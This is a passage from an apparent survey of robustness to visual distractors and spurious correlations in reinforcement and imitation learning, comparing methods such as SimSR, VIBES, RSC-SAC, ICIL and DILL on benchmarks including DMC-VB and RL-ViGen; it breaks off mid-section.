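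| Method | Bisimulation-type loss | Self-prediction | Without layer normalisation | With layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | No | No | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | No | Yes | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | Yes | Yes | 226 | 312 |
| DBC-normed | Yes | Yes | 520 | 570 |
| MICo | Yes | No | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | Yes | Yes | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | Yes | Yes | 776 | 772 |

Adding layer normalisation more than doubled DeepMDP's average score and brought it level with SimSR, without any bisimulation loss. SimSR's score hardly changed, presumably because it already normalised its representation. When Luo and colleagues removed self-prediction from a basic version of SimSR, its performance on noisy tasks fell sharply. Normalisation and self-prediction together therefore explain most of SimSR's lead.

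One possible reason that normalisation and self-prediction work well together is that normalisation stops the encoder from reducing the self-prediction error by shrinking its output. Dividing every representation by ten divides the squared error by a hundred without improving the representation. This can't be the whole explanation, because SAC also improved and has no self-prediction loss.

The comparison between DBC and DeepMDP is the strongest evidence against bisimulation losses. Luo and colleagues trained DBC with the same two prediction losses as DeepMDP plus a metric loss. With layer normalisation, DBC scored 478 points less than DeepMDP, which agrees with Tomar and colleagues' less controlled comparison. The results don't transfer directly to images. There, every method except SimSR already used layer normalisation, and the best method, RAP, also has a metric loss. Removing layer normalisation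 from the image encoders made every method much worse.

Other kinds of normalisation have different effects. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Normalization Enhances Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, tested policies on DMControl-GB after training on clean scenes. Their main component, CrossNorm, exchanges the average and spread of a feature between training images. For a feature value X in one image and the same feature Y in another, it computes

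new X = (X − average of X) / spread of X × spread of Y + average of Y

CrossNorm replaces a feature's average and spread in one image with those from another image. Suppose the feature averages 10 with a spread of 2 in the first image, and 4 with a spread of 1 in the second. A value of 14 in the first image then becomes 6. It is still two spreads above average, so the pattern in the image survives while its overall level and contrast change. CrossNorm computes the second image's average and spread on a random crop, because images from a single DMControl scene would otherwise be too similar for the exchange to have much effect. CrossNorm is switched off at test time.

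A second component, SelfNorm, learns to adjust each feature's average and spread, and it stays on during testing. Over four tasks, the combination raised DrQ's average score from 590 to 708 on video_easy and from 156 to 257 on video_hard. It also raised SVEA's average on video_hard from 502 to 615. The combination required no photographs or new loss, but DrQ's score on video_hard remained low.

Most of the benefit came from CrossNorm, which works like an augmentation applied to features instead of images. SelfNorm alone cut DrQ's return on Walker Walk with video_easy from 682 to 207. Batch normalisation cut the return to 479, probably because it relies on feature averages from the clean scene, which no longer hold when the background changes. PIE-G, by contrast, uses batch normalisation to adapt its ImageNet features to DMControl.

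### The denoising factor

Returns can't show directly whether an encoder ignores the background, so Luo and colleagues also measured distances between representations. They took images from a policy's own experience and calculated two averages:

- **D_same:** the distance between two images that show the same task state with different noise.
- **D_random:** the distance between two images drawn at random from the policy's experience.

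The denoising factor combines them:

denoising factor = (D_random − D_same) / (D_random + D_same)

If images of the same state are 1 apart on average and random images are 3 apart, the factor is (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5. An encoder that ignores noise completely has a D_same of 0 and a factor of 1. The factor is 0 if changing the background moves the representation as far as switching to a random image. A negative factor would mean images of the same state are further apart than random ones.

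The denoising factor doesn't change when an encoder multiplies all its outputs by ten, whereas ϱ, the distance between clean and distracted representations in Lyu and colleagues' bound, does. But a high factor doesn't guarantee that the encoder has kept everything the task needs. An encoder that recorded only the height of a walker's torso would have a factor of 1, though a policy also needs information about the legs to make the walker walk.

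The factor also depends on the policy that collected the images. Suppose a walker lies on the ground for most of each episode, so that its random images are 1.5 apart instead of 3. With D_same still at 1, the factor falls from 0.5 to 0.2, although the encoder is no more sensitive to the background. Luo and colleagues therefore don't consider comparisons between encoders rigorous when different policies collected the images.

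### An encoder that the policy never uses

To compare methods more fairly, Luo and colleagues trained a second encoder alongside the agent. A SAC agent with layer normalisation acts in the environment and trains its own encoder as usual. The second, isolated encoder learns from the same experience, but only through the loss under study. The agent never uses this encoder, so the quality of its representation can't affect which images the agent collects. If a metric loss needs a model of what happens next, that model trains separately and can't change the isolated encoder.

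Encoders trained only on a metric loss filtered out some noise, but those trained only on self-prediction generally filtered out more. Adding either reward prediction or a metric loss to self-prediction made little further difference. Layer normalisation greatly improved the encoders trained on self-prediction but helped those trained on metric losses only modestly.

Self-prediction worked without reward prediction here, whereas Tomar and colleagues' encoder collapsed. A likely reason is that Luo and colleagues compute the target with a slowly updated copy of the encoder and prevent the loss from changing the target directly, which makes it harder for the prediction and target to shrink to the same constant.

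MICo had a low denoising factor, as expected from theory. The MICo distance between two images of the same state is generally not zero, so even a perfectly trained encoder would give them different representations.

The isolated test is good evidence that metric losses add little when self-prediction and normalisation are present, but Luo and colleagues ran it on the six tasks with noisy state variables, not on images. An image encoder has to locate the robot before it can filter out distractors, and a metric loss might help more with that. RAP's lead on image tasks is consistent with this possibility.

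### Nearest neighbours in Realistic ManiSkill

A representation that keeps the background can still support a good policy. Freed and colleagues found this when they compared VIBES and DreamerV3 on Realistic ManiSkill, where a robot arm works in front of still photographs of indoor scenes. The table gives average returns with 95% confidence intervals. Freed and colleagues took the scores for HRSSM, TIA, Denoised MDP and RePo from the HRSSM paper.

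| Method | Learned weights (millions) | Lift Cube | Turn Faucet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, large | 10.5 | 607 ± 10 | 851 ± 70 |
| VIBES | 3.3 | 562 ± 69 | 757 ± 76 |
| VIBES, no adversary | 1.4 | 509 ± 81 | 365 ± 261 |
| DreamerV3, small | 0.7 | 435 ± 87 | 105 ± 27 |
| HRSSM | 11.0 | 284 ± 68 | 278 ± 78 |
| TIA | 13.8 | 274 ± 196 | 47 ± 26 |
| Denoised MDP | 7.5 | 155 ± 80 | 71 ± 31 |
| RePo | 1.7 | 83 ± 18 | 92 ± 70 |

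The large DreamerV3 model had the higher average on both tasks, but neither difference from VIBES was statistically significant (p = 0.25 and 0.11). As Freed and colleagues point out, this doesn't show that the methods are equally good. DreamerV3 also had about 203,000 interactions with the environment and VIBES only 100,000, although both received about the same number of training updates.

To test how much the representations reflected the background, Freed and colleagues encoded 50 episodes of 100 frames for each of six training runs. For every frame, they found the five frames from other episodes with the most similar representations and counted how many showed the same indoor scene. On Lift Cube, the share was 8.0% for VIBES and 40.9% for the large DreamerV3 model; on Turn Faucet, it was 5.6% and 41.0%. An encoder that ignored the background would score about 1.1%, because there are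 88 scenes.

The figure of 41% understates how strongly DreamerV3 groups frames by scene. With 50 episodes and 88 scenes, many scenes appear only once, and a frame from such an episode can't have a neighbour with the same background. If the program draws scenes independently with equal chances, the probability that at least one of the other 49 episodes shares a frame's scene is

1 − (87/88)⁴⁹ ≈ 43%

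DreamerV3 was therefore close to the maximum. When another episode with the same scene was available, nearly all of its closest neighbours came from that episode. By the same calculation, the share for VIBES was about a fifth on Lift Cube and about an eighth on Turn Faucet, so the background still had some influence, but much less.

DreamerV3 could still earn a high return because a policy doesn't have to use everything in its representation. Suppose a representation has two numbers, one for the scene and one for the cube's height. The first number differs by 10 between scenes, while the cube's height changes the second by at most 1. Nearest neighbours will always share a scene, but a policy can still get the cube's exact height from the second number.

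Keeping the background does seem to lower scores when the model is small, as the earlier comparison of the two DreamerV3 sizes suggested. On Turn Faucet, VIBES without its adversary scored an average of 260 points more than the small DreamerV3 model, with about twice as many weights, even though two of its six runs failed to learn the task. The full VIBES model was more reliable, which suggests that its adversary also helps early in training.

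Ignoring the background should matter more in unfamiliar scenes, but Freed and colleagues didn't test this with Realistic ManiSkill. They drew training and evaluation scenes from the same set of 88, so a policy can learn how to act in each one. In the two-number example, a new scene might change the second number as well as the first, which would give the policy the wrong height for the cube. VIBES did far better than DreamerV3 on the Distracting Control Suite with held-out background videos, but the backgrounds also moved, and the camera and colours changed, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of new backgrounds.

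Another limitation of Lift Cube is that every episode starts from the same state, so a policy could in principle learn a fixed series of movements that lifts the cube without looking at it. A run with the camera turned away would show how much the task requires vision. Training on some of the 88 scenes and testing on the rest would show whether VIBES's weaker dependence on the background improves its returns in new rooms.

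## Experiments in which an irrelevant feature predicts the right action

As the left-or-right example showed, a low score on a new background doesn't prove that a policy used the training background to choose its actions. To test for a learned shortcut, researchers link an irrelevant feature to the task state, the right action or the reward during training, and then break or reverse the link at test time.

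Most distractor benchmarks have no such link. The Distracting Control Suite, for example, picks its videos at random. Whichever way the walker's legs should move next, every video is equally likely to be behind them, so apart from chance correlations

P(best action | background) = P(best action)

A policy can't raise its return by using the video, and the test has no shortcut to expose.

Swapping a link also keeps the individual features familiar. If green cubes lie on the left in training and on the right at test, training already included green cubes and cubes on the right, but not the combination. The score might still fall because the combination is unfamiliar, so the most informative experiments also record what the policy does instead of the correct action, or include a control policy trained with the same feature varying at random.

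### A new display of the same state

Song and colleagues, who had found the misleading scoreboard in Sonic, reproduced the problem in tasks where they could control it. Each of their "levels" has the same physics and reward but displays the state s differently:

observation = [W_c × s, W_θ × s]

The matrix W_c is the same on every level, while W_θ is random and changes from level to level. Within a level, both halves of the observation reveal the state, so a policy can act well by using either one. Only a policy that uses the first half will work on a new level.

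Suppose the state is a single number s and the best action is −s. On a training level that displays (s, s), a linear policy acts perfectly if its two weights add up to −1. Gradient descent that starts from zero gives each input a weight of −0.5, because both receive the same gradient. On a test level that displays (s, −s), the two inputs cancel and the policy always outputs 0. Training on both levels would leave −1 and 0 as the only weights that solve the task.

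Song and colleagues first studied linear policies on a standard control problem with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, using 100 relevant inputs and 1,000 irrelevant ones. The gap between training and test performance grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant inputs. Adding or widening linear layers narrowed the gap, which is surprising because a stack of linear layers can compute only what a single one can. Song and colleagues call this effect implicit regularisation, meaning that gradient descent in the larger network tends to find a simpler policy.

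They then trained PPO on ten levels each of several Gym tasks, including some in MuJoCo, with 30 relevant and 100 irrelevant inputs. Test returns improved noticeably in Swimmer but not in some other tasks. Wider networks generalised better in Swimmer, though the benefit of extra width or depth depended on the task and the activation function.

An image version of the experiment turned the state into an 84 × 84 picture. Half of the picture was generated the same way on every level, and the other half was generated differently on each level. Three convolutional networks ranked in the same order as on CoinRun, a platform game. NatureCNN did worst, IMPALA did better and a larger IMPALA did best. In another test, the networks received only the changing half, so they could succeed only by memorising each level. On the linear control problem, NatureCNN could memorise 30 levels but not 50, IMPALA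 could memorise 2 but not 5, and the larger IMPALA could not memorise 2.

Size alone can't explain these results. NatureCNN has 600,000 weights and IMPALA 622,000, a difference of under 4%, but IMPALA also has residual connections, which let a signal skip layers. Among the image-classification networks that Song and colleagues tested on CoinRun, VGG-16 scored 3.0 on new levels and the far smaller MobileNet-v2 scored 5.5, although their training scores were closer, at 9.0 and 10.0. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that some ways of enlarging a network make it rely less on misleading inputs.

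### A policy that sees its last action

In imitation learning, a policy learns from recordings of an expert instead of from rewards. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, trains a network to predict the expert's action from each observation. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) showed that extra information can make such a policy worse. Its example is a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the light can predict braking very well from it, but the light is an effect of braking, not a reason to brake.

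An expert's previous action can cause the same problem. Suppose a driver starts or stops braking in only 2% of recorded steps. A policy that copies the previous action predicts 98% of the recording correctly. But when that policy drives, it starts without braking and so never brakes. Experimenters don't have to reverse the correlation to test for this, because the correlation breaks as soon as the policy's own actions replace the expert's.

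De Haan and colleagues tested how seeing the previous action affects policies trained to imitate an expert in MountainCar, the MuJoCo task Hopper and three Atari games. In MountainCar and Hopper, one policy received the previous action as part of the state, and a comparison policy received random noise in its place. In the Atari games, a small number drawn on the screen showed the previous action. Both policies predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. With more demonstrations, the comparison policy approached the expert's return, whereas the policy with the previous action needed many more demonstrations to catch up or never did. In Pong, the policy with the previous action predicted the expert's actions better than the comparison policy but played worse.

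De Haan and colleagues also cite a driving experiment by other researchers in which no one had deliberately added the cue. A policy given the car's past positions predicted the recorded driving better than one without them, but it needed human intervention more than twice as often (2.94 interventions versus 1.30).

Their remedy is to train one network that can act with any subset of its inputs:

1. During training, a random mask switches each input on or off, and the network learns to predict the expert's action from whatever remains.
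2. The program runs the policy in the environment with different masks and records the return of each episode.
3. A linear regression estimates how much each input adds to the return, and the program tries promising masks more often.
4. The final policy uses the mask that the regression rates highest.

Hopper's 14 inputs allow 2¹⁴ = 16,384 masks, but the regression fits only one weight per input. The search found the correct inputs within tens of episodes and recovered most of the lost return. Another version does not need returns because an expert labels situations in which the masks lead to different actions.

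Both versions require each input to represent a single variable. When de Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's inputs with a random rotation, the return after the search fell from −137 to −145, and the return in the version with expert labels fell from −140 to −165. For the Atari games, they first had to train a network to compress each image into 30 or 50 roughly separate features.

### Eight tasks with changed patterns

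*Seeing is not Believing* applies the design to reinforcement learning. Ding and colleagues built four driving tasks in the simulator Carla and four robot-arm tasks in Robosuite, which runs on MuJoCo. The policies receive lists of state variables, not images. The table shows each training pattern and the scores after that pattern changed. Scores are scaled so that SAC has 1.00 before the change.

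| Task | Pattern in training | SAC after | RSC-SAC before | RSC-SAC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | Green cube on the left, red cube on the right | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Wipe | Direction of a dirty strip matches the side a cube is on | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Stack | Cube and plate on the same side | 0.26 | 1.04 | 0.77 |
| Door | Low handle on a near door, high handle on a far one | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.61 |
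| Brightness | Heavy traffic by day, none in the evening | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| CarType | Slow trucks, fast motorcycles | 0.63 | 0.96 | 1.03 |
| Crossing | Pedestrians cross only on green | 0.81 | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| Behavior | The other car always speeds up | 0.13 | 1.06 | 1.02 |

In the Robosuite tasks, SAC kept an average of 27% of its score, even though its inputs still contained all the information it needed. Lift is the clearest example of a deliberately introduced spurious correlation, because the cube's colour doesn't affect how to lift it and the test only swaps which colour appears on which side.

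Some of the other tasks test something other than reliance on an irrelevant feature. In Stack and Door, both correlated features matter to the task. In Behavior, the other car brakes and blocks the road at test time, which changes what happens after the policy acts. SAC's fall to 0.13 could therefore be due to unfamiliar traffic behaviour as much as to reliance on a shortcut.

DBC, the bisimulation method, scored 0.27 on Lift before the swap and 0.12 after it. It had hardly learned the task, so these scores are weak evidence about whether bisimulation prevents shortcuts.

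### How RSC-SAC breaks the link

RSC-SAC, the method that Ding and colleagues propose, adds artificial experience to SAC's training data. Its steps are:

1. The policy acts, and the program stores each state, action, reward and next state in a buffer.
2. The program draws a batch from the buffer and selects a set share of it to modify.
3. In each selected state, it picks one variable at random and replaces its value with the value from another state in the batch.
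4. A learned model predicts the reward and next state that would follow from the modified state and the original action.
5. The model trains on the real data, with a penalty on the number of links between its inputs and outputs.
6. SAC trains on the mixture of real and modified experience.

In step 3, the program chooses the other state that differs most in the selected variable and least in the rest. For variable i, it maximises

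(difference in variable i)² / (sum of squared differences in all other variables)

Suppose a red cube lies 0.05 metres right of centre, and the program has selected the colour, coded as 1 for red and 0 for green. One green cube in the batch lies 0.05 metres left of centre and another 0.20 metres left. If nothing else differs, the ratios for these two cubes are 1 / 0.10² = 100 and 1 / 0.25² = 16. The program takes the colour from the nearer cube and produces a green cube on the right, a combination that never occurred in training.

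The model then has to predict what happens to this cube. If it has itself learned to infer position from colour, it might predict that the green cube moves back to the left. The penalty on links discourages this, because the current position predicts the next position precisely and makes the colour redundant. RSC-SAC's score on Behavior after the change fell from 1.02 to 0.51 without the learned graph of links, and to 0.66 without replacing variables.

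Ordinary robust training doesn't solve the problem, because it usually adds small random changes to each state, and these rarely turn a red cube into a green one. After the swap, a version of SAC trained with Gaussian noise scored 0.31 on Lift, below plain SAC's 0.58. Conversely, RSC-SAC gave no protection against strong random noise in Lift, where it scored 0.44 and SAC 0.46, so coping with noise and avoiding shortcuts are evidently separate abilities.

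RSC-SAC worked well when it modified between 20% and 70% of the data. At 1% it was no more robust than SAC, and above 80% it did badly even before the change. Some modifications break real relationships between variables, a problem that Ding and colleagues leave open.

The method doesn't carry over directly to images. In a list of state variables, the cube's colour can be a single entry, but in an image it affects hundreds of pixels, and replacing one pixel doesn't change the cube's colour. Ding and colleagues suggest that models which separate an image into meaningful factors could make the method work on images, but they did not test this.

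### More and more noise variables

A program can also compare environments in which the link between the irrelevant feature and the right action differs, instead of changing the data. *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies* (Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2023) applies the invariance argument from the theory section to an expert's actions instead of rewards. Its method, ICIL, learns only from recordings, without acting in the environment.

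ICIL splits each observation into a shared representation, on which the policy acts, and a noise representation specific to each environment. It trains them with several losses:

- As in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, the encoder learns to hide the environment's identity from a classifier.
- The two representations together have to predict the next observation.
- They should contain as little information about each other as possible.
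- The policy has to predict the expert's action from the shared representation.
- The policy's actions should lead to observations like those in the expert's recordings.

Bica and colleagues adapted the same paper's test with misleading copies to the Gym version of CartPole. They copied the cart's velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, and again multiplied the copies by 1 in one training environment and by 2 in the other. At test time, the multipliers were random numbers between −1 and 1. A negative multiplier reverses a copy's sign, so a policy that relies on the copy may push the cart the wrong way.

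Behavioural cloning did well in the training environments but failed to generalise to the new multipliers. ICIL generalised better. Of its losses, the one that hides the environment's identity mattered most. To make the test harder, Bica and colleagues increased the number of misleading inputs from 3 to 6, 9 and 12, with five expert recordings from each training environment. ICIL's return held up, while the returns of behavioural cloning and another imitation method fell considerably more.

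This test is small. CartPole has only four real state variables, the Gym version doesn't use MuJoCo, and all the misleading inputs are simple multiples of real ones. The design also gives ICIL the variation it needs, since the multipliers differ between the two training environments while the useful inputs stay the same. The test shows that ICIL can use such a difference, but not that ordinary robot recordings contain one.

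### Background colour and a pulled book

The way people collect robot demonstrations can make an irrelevant feature predict the right action. If an operator records one movement in front of a white board and another in front of a dark one, the background predicts the movement. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), a Stanford dissertation, tests this kind of correlation in its Bookshelf experiment, where background colour in the demonstrations correlated with the motion for pulling out a book.

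Agia's remedy is Cupid, which selects training demonstrations by their estimated effect on the policy's success. It runs the trained policy, records which attempts succeed, and uses influence functions to trace the outcomes back to individual demonstrations. An influence function estimates what would happen if one demonstration counted slightly more in training, without retraining the policy. In its standard form,

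influence on return ≈ −(gradient of return)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the demonstration's loss)

where H describes the curvature of the training loss. A positive value means that giving the demonstration more weight should raise the return. Rebalancing the Bookshelf demonstrations with Cupid raised success from a reported 44% to 84%.

Cupid doesn't have to be told that the background is the problem, but it needs attempts in which relying on the background leads to failure. If the background predicted the right action in every attempt, as it does in the demonstrations, the shortcut would succeed, and the demonstrations that teach it would look helpful.

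### Camera viewpoint and the wrong task

Shortcuts are easier to identify in vision-language-action models because these models follow instructions. If a model is told to do one task but performs another that was linked to the camera's viewpoint in training, it is probably relying on the viewpoint rather than the instruction.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, from September 2026, runs this test in LIBERO, a set of robot-arm tasks also built on MuJoCo. The model trains on one group of tasks seen only from the left and another seen only from the right, and is then tested with the viewpoints swapped. Besides success, the study reports a "shortcut degree", which measures how far the model instead performs the group of tasks that were paired with that viewpoint in training.

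The method, DILL, starts by training two video encoders on altered robot recordings:

- **Task encoder:** learns to give similar outputs for the same clip with two different viewpoints, backgrounds or camera settings.
- **Domain encoder:** learns to give similar outputs for different clips altered in the same way.

A further loss discourages the two outputs from sharing information. The robot's policy then learns to predict the task encoder's output for the next few frames. It acts on that prediction and on a representation of the current image, which another loss separates from the domain encoder's output.

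| Policy | Success with swapped views | Shortcut degree |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0 | 0.73 |
| Predicts ordinary features of future frames | 0 | 0.65 |
| Predicts the task encoder's output only | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| Full DILL | 0.58 | 0.05 |

The first row is unusually direct evidence of a shortcut, because the policy could still perform a task from the new viewpoint but usually performed the wrong one. A standard distractor benchmark would record only a score of zero, not which task the policy performed.

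Comparing the second and third rows isolates the effect of the prediction target, because those two policies have the same design and train on the same altered recordings. Predicting the future didn't prevent the shortcut when the target still contained the viewpoint. The full method still had some failures that the shortcut doesn't explain. If both numbers are shares of the same trials, the policy completed neither the requested task nor the linked one in about 37% of them.

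A real-robot test of DILL paired each target colour with a viewpoint and then swapped the pairs. Behavioural cloning followed the instruction in 29.7% of trials and had a shortcut degree of 47.2%. DILL followed it in 80.2%, with no observed shortcuts. A version of DILL that used the task encoder's output for current frames instead of future ones reached 83.3%, also with no observed shortcuts. Removing the viewpoint from the representation therefore appears to matter more here than predicting the future.

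DILL also did well when the tests changed only the scene's appearance, averaging 69.1% success compared with 38.2% for behavioural cloning on the same altered recordings. But on new backgrounds, another model, OpenVLA-OFT, reached 93.6% compared with DILL's 70.0%. No single appearance test can replace a test in which an irrelevant feature is deliberately linked to the right action.

### What the remedies need to know

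When an irrelevant feature predicts the right action in every training example, it may be impossible to tell from the recorded actions alone which feature matters. Each remedy therefore needs additional information or an additional assumption.

| Remedy | Example | What it needs in advance | When it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturb the feature | RSC-SAC | Separate state variables, and a model that predicts unseen combinations | The change breaks a real relationship, or the input is an image |
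| Switch inputs off | De Haan and colleagues' masks | Separate inputs, plus trial episodes or an expert | One input mixes relevant and irrelevant features |
| Compare environments | ICIL | At least two labelled environments with different links | The link is equally strong in all of them |
| Remove listed factors | DILL | A list of irrelevant visual factors and a way to alter them | The shortcut isn't on the list, or a listed factor matters |
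| Reweight the data | Cupid | Test attempts with known outcomes, and demonstrations that break the link | Every demonstration follows the link |

Reweighting is the easiest to apply to an existing dataset, but its cost rises quickly as the link gets stronger. Suppose 95 of 100 demonstrations follow a link and 5 break it. To balance them, each of the 5 has to count 19 times as much as each of the others. By the usual formula for weighted samples, the dataset then carries as much information as

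(95 × 1 + 5 × 19)² / (95 × 1² + 5 × 19²) = 19

equally weighted demonstrations. Any accident in those five, such as an unusually slow movement, also counts 19 times. If all 100 follow the link, no weights can balance them, and somebody has to record new ones.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) assumes that the previous action is the misleading feature. The method can therefore learn from recordings alone, without the trial episodes that de Haan and colleagues need, but it doesn't address other shortcuts. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, decide which features to mask by controlling how each episode starts. They tested this on CartPole and Reacher without expert queries or rewards, but again assumed that the observation was already split into separate features. *GABRIL*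 (2025) records where people look and trains the policy to attend to the same places.

A policy that learns to ignore irrelevant features can still fail if it loses useful information along with them. *What Matters, When?* (Chavan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports this in a test that added distractors but no deliberate spurious correlation. A simulated robot arm had to put an object into a container whose position varied. One policy trained on images with extra objects pasted in, and its representation hardly changed when distractors appeared at test. A second policy also learned where to direct its attention and received cropped pictures of the correct object and container. Its representation changed more but kept clearer information about where the container was. After a successful pick and lift, the second policy placed the object correctly every time, compared with 66.3% of the time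 for the first.

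## Recorded datasets and robot arms

Physical robots collect experience slowly, so many robot policies learn from recordings instead of by trial and error. These policies can't move the camera or try another action during training, so irrelevant features that vary with relevant ones in the recordings can mislead them throughout. A policy that learns by trial and error may also follow a misleading feature for a while, but it then earns less reward and can correct itself.

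Small datasets can contain such links by accident. Suppose somebody records 20 demonstrations of the robot that must go left or right, five in front of each of four backgrounds, with the target on a random side each time. For any one background, the chance that all five demonstrations have the target on the same side is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16. The chance of this happening for at least one of the four is

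1 − (15/16)⁴ ≈ 23%

The policy could then learn to choose a side based on that background alone. A robot that learned by acting would soon encounter the missing combination.

### What DMC-VB contains

*DMC-VB* (Ortiz, Dedieu and colleagues, 2024) is a large collection of datasets for studying how policies learn from recorded data with distractors. It covers Walker Walk, Cheetah Run, Humanoid Walk and seven mazes in which a four-legged "ant" has to reach a green sphere. Each dataset contains a million steps, or about 2,000 episodes in the walking and running tasks. Every step includes both the image and the exact state, so researchers can measure how much worse a policy performs when it works from images instead of states. VD4RL, an earlier, similar collection, had 100,000 steps per dataset and no states.

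The walking and running tasks have a version without distractors, plus static and dynamic versions that use the Distracting Control Suite to vary the background, camera and body colour. The backgrounds in these two versions are pictures or videos of computer-generated falling objects. The mazes vary in the textures and colours of their floors and walls. None of these distractors is deliberately linked to the right action.

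To get recordings of different quality, Ortiz and colleagues trained a policy on the exact state for each task and saved it at several stages:

- **Expert:** the first version to reach 95% of the final return.
- **Medium:** a version that reaches 50% of the final return.
- **Mixed:** eight versions between 0% and 50%.
- **Random:** actions chosen at random.

On Walker Walk, these recordings have average returns of 958, 514, 178 and 40. Ortiz and colleagues stopped training the expert at 95% because its behaviour became less varied beyond that point.

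### Copying the expert, with and without pretraining

Behavioural cloning, the simplest method in the comparison, here trains the encoder and policy together. The alternatives train the encoder first, freeze it, and then train only the policy by behavioural cloning. Ortiz and colleagues pretrained encoders to infer actions from successive images (inverse dynamics), predict the next representation, rebuild the image or predict the exact state. They also tried DINO, an existing image encoder. Finally, they tested TD3-BC, an offline reinforcement learning algorithm that trains the policy to choose actions with a high estimated value while staying close to the recorded ones.

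The policies were trained on recordings with distractors and then tested with new distractors of the same kind. The table shows returns after training on expert recordings.

| Training | Walker, clean | Walker, dynamic | Cheetah, clean | Cheetah, dynamic | Humanoid, clean | Humanoid, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 948 | 913 | 861 | 329 | 587 | 82 |
| TD3-BC | 950 | 881 | 866 | 288 | 364 | 29 |
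| Inverse dynamics first | 947 | 883 | 824 | 250 | 428 | 61 |
| State prediction first | 954 | 886 | 888 | 326 | 116 | 45 |
| Reconstruction first | 932 | 294 | 543 | 228 | 57 | 13 |
| DINO encoder | 594 | 33 | 254 | 120 | 36 | 9 |
| Next representation first | 59 | 33 | 155 | 13 | 24 | 2 |
| Behavioural cloning from the exact state | 960 | 960 | 890 | 890 | 780 | 780 |

Neither pretraining nor offline reinforcement learning helped. Among the methods that used only images, inverse dynamics came closest to plain behavioural cloning. Small differences between scores mean little, because each score is the best of 20 evaluations during training, and the published errors cover variation between 30 test episodes, not between training runs. On Cheetah Run and Humanoid Walk, dynamic distractors lowered scores by much more than this uncertainty.

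Ortiz and colleagues then trained decoders to recover the image and the exact state from each frozen encoder. Reconstruction preserved the image best but lost much of the state. Behavioural cloning and inverse dynamics discarded the background and body colour but kept the state.

The failure of next-representation prediction does not necessarily contradict Luo and colleagues' finding that this objective filtered out noise well, because an encoder can ignore noise and still lose the robot's pose. In DMC-VB, the encoder trained this way had the largest errors in recovering the state. Luo and colleagues also measured how well their isolated encoders ignored noise, not how well a policy could use their output to act.

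In the mazes, every form of pretraining lowered the score. Inverse dynamics pretraining may not have encoded the green sphere because the ant can't move it, as in the earlier robot hand example. Behavioural cloning has to encode the sphere because the expert's actions depend on its position.

### When worse demonstrations give better policies

With dynamic distractors, plain behavioural cloning scored higher on Cheetah Run when trained on medium recordings (417) than on expert ones (329). The gap was larger on Humanoid Walk (238 versus 82). Without distractors, expert recordings produced better policies on both tasks.

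Ortiz and colleagues attribute this to the wider range of situations in the medium recordings. An expert rarely stumbles, so its recordings contain few examples of recovery. If a distractor causes a slightly wrong action, the robot may enter a posture the policy has never learned to handle. A medium policy makes more mistakes, and its recordings include how it recovers from them.

Pretraining helped when expert recordings were scarce. In one experiment, Ortiz and colleagues trained encoders on the full mixed dataset and then trained policies on 20 expert episodes, or 1% of the expert data. These policies did better than ones trained only on the 20 episodes, especially with distractors. Adding the mixed recordings to the expert ones made behavioural cloning worse, because the policy also copied the poor actions.

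Pretraining with behavioural cloning and with inverse dynamics gave similar results in this experiment, so the choice of objective mattered little. The benefit therefore seems to come mostly from the larger number of images.

A second experiment used maze recordings with the green sphere hidden. Ortiz and colleagues pretrained encoders on a million steps towards random goals, then trained policies on ten expert episodes with a fixed start and goal. Pretraining helped here too. Behavioural cloning was the better pretraining objective, whereas an earlier study had found inverse dynamics better for hidden goals.

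### Five kinds of task in RL-ViGen

DMC-VB varies the recordings but keeps to simulated walking, running and maze tasks. Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *RL-ViGen* to cover a wider range of tasks because they feared that researchers were fitting their methods to DMControl-GB. It combines walking robots in DMControl, robot arms in Robosuite, a robot hand in Adroit, driving in Carla and indoor navigation in Habitat. It tests how well methods handle changes in appearance, camera view, lighting, scene structure and the type of robot.

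The benchmark includes eight methods in one codebase. All policies are trained in a fixed scene, then tested in changed ones. Yuan and colleagues did five training runs for each task. No method performed best on every test.

| Task | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Walking robots | Colours and light | Methods close together; SVEA ahead on the easy level |
| Robot arms | Colours and light | PIE-G slightly ahead of SGQN and SRM |
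| Robot hand | Colours, video and light | PIE-G ahead, particularly on hard levels |
| Robot hand | Camera | PIE-G and SGQN ahead for small changes; only SGQN coped with large ones |
| Driving | Weather and light | SRM ahead |
| Driving | Road layout | All methods did poorly |
| Indoor navigation | Appearance and light | PIE-G ahead |
| Robot arms | A different model of arm | All methods did poorly |

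New road layouts and robot arms change how the scene looks and can also change what the robot's actions do, so a policy could ignore every irrelevant feature and still fail.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that some of these differences arise because SRM's frequency-based augmentation resembles the effects of rain and darkness in the driving test. They also suggest that SGQN's search for important pixels may be harder when the camera looks out from the robot and the robot isn't visible. They did not test these explanations separately.

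In the driving task, DrQ kept some of its performance in new weather, but Yuan and colleagues suspect that its policy had collapsed to nearly the same distribution of actions for every image. As in the control experiments with noise and a backward-facing camera, a policy may appear robust because it makes little use of the image.

### VIGOR on Robosuite

Park and colleagues used the RL-ViGen protocol to compare nine methods on DMControl and four Robosuite tasks. In the Robosuite tests, the easy level changes the background's appearance. The hard level adds a moving light and a new arm colour, and the extreme level adds a background video. The table shows each method's average returns over all three levels and ten training runs, along with its DMControl rank.

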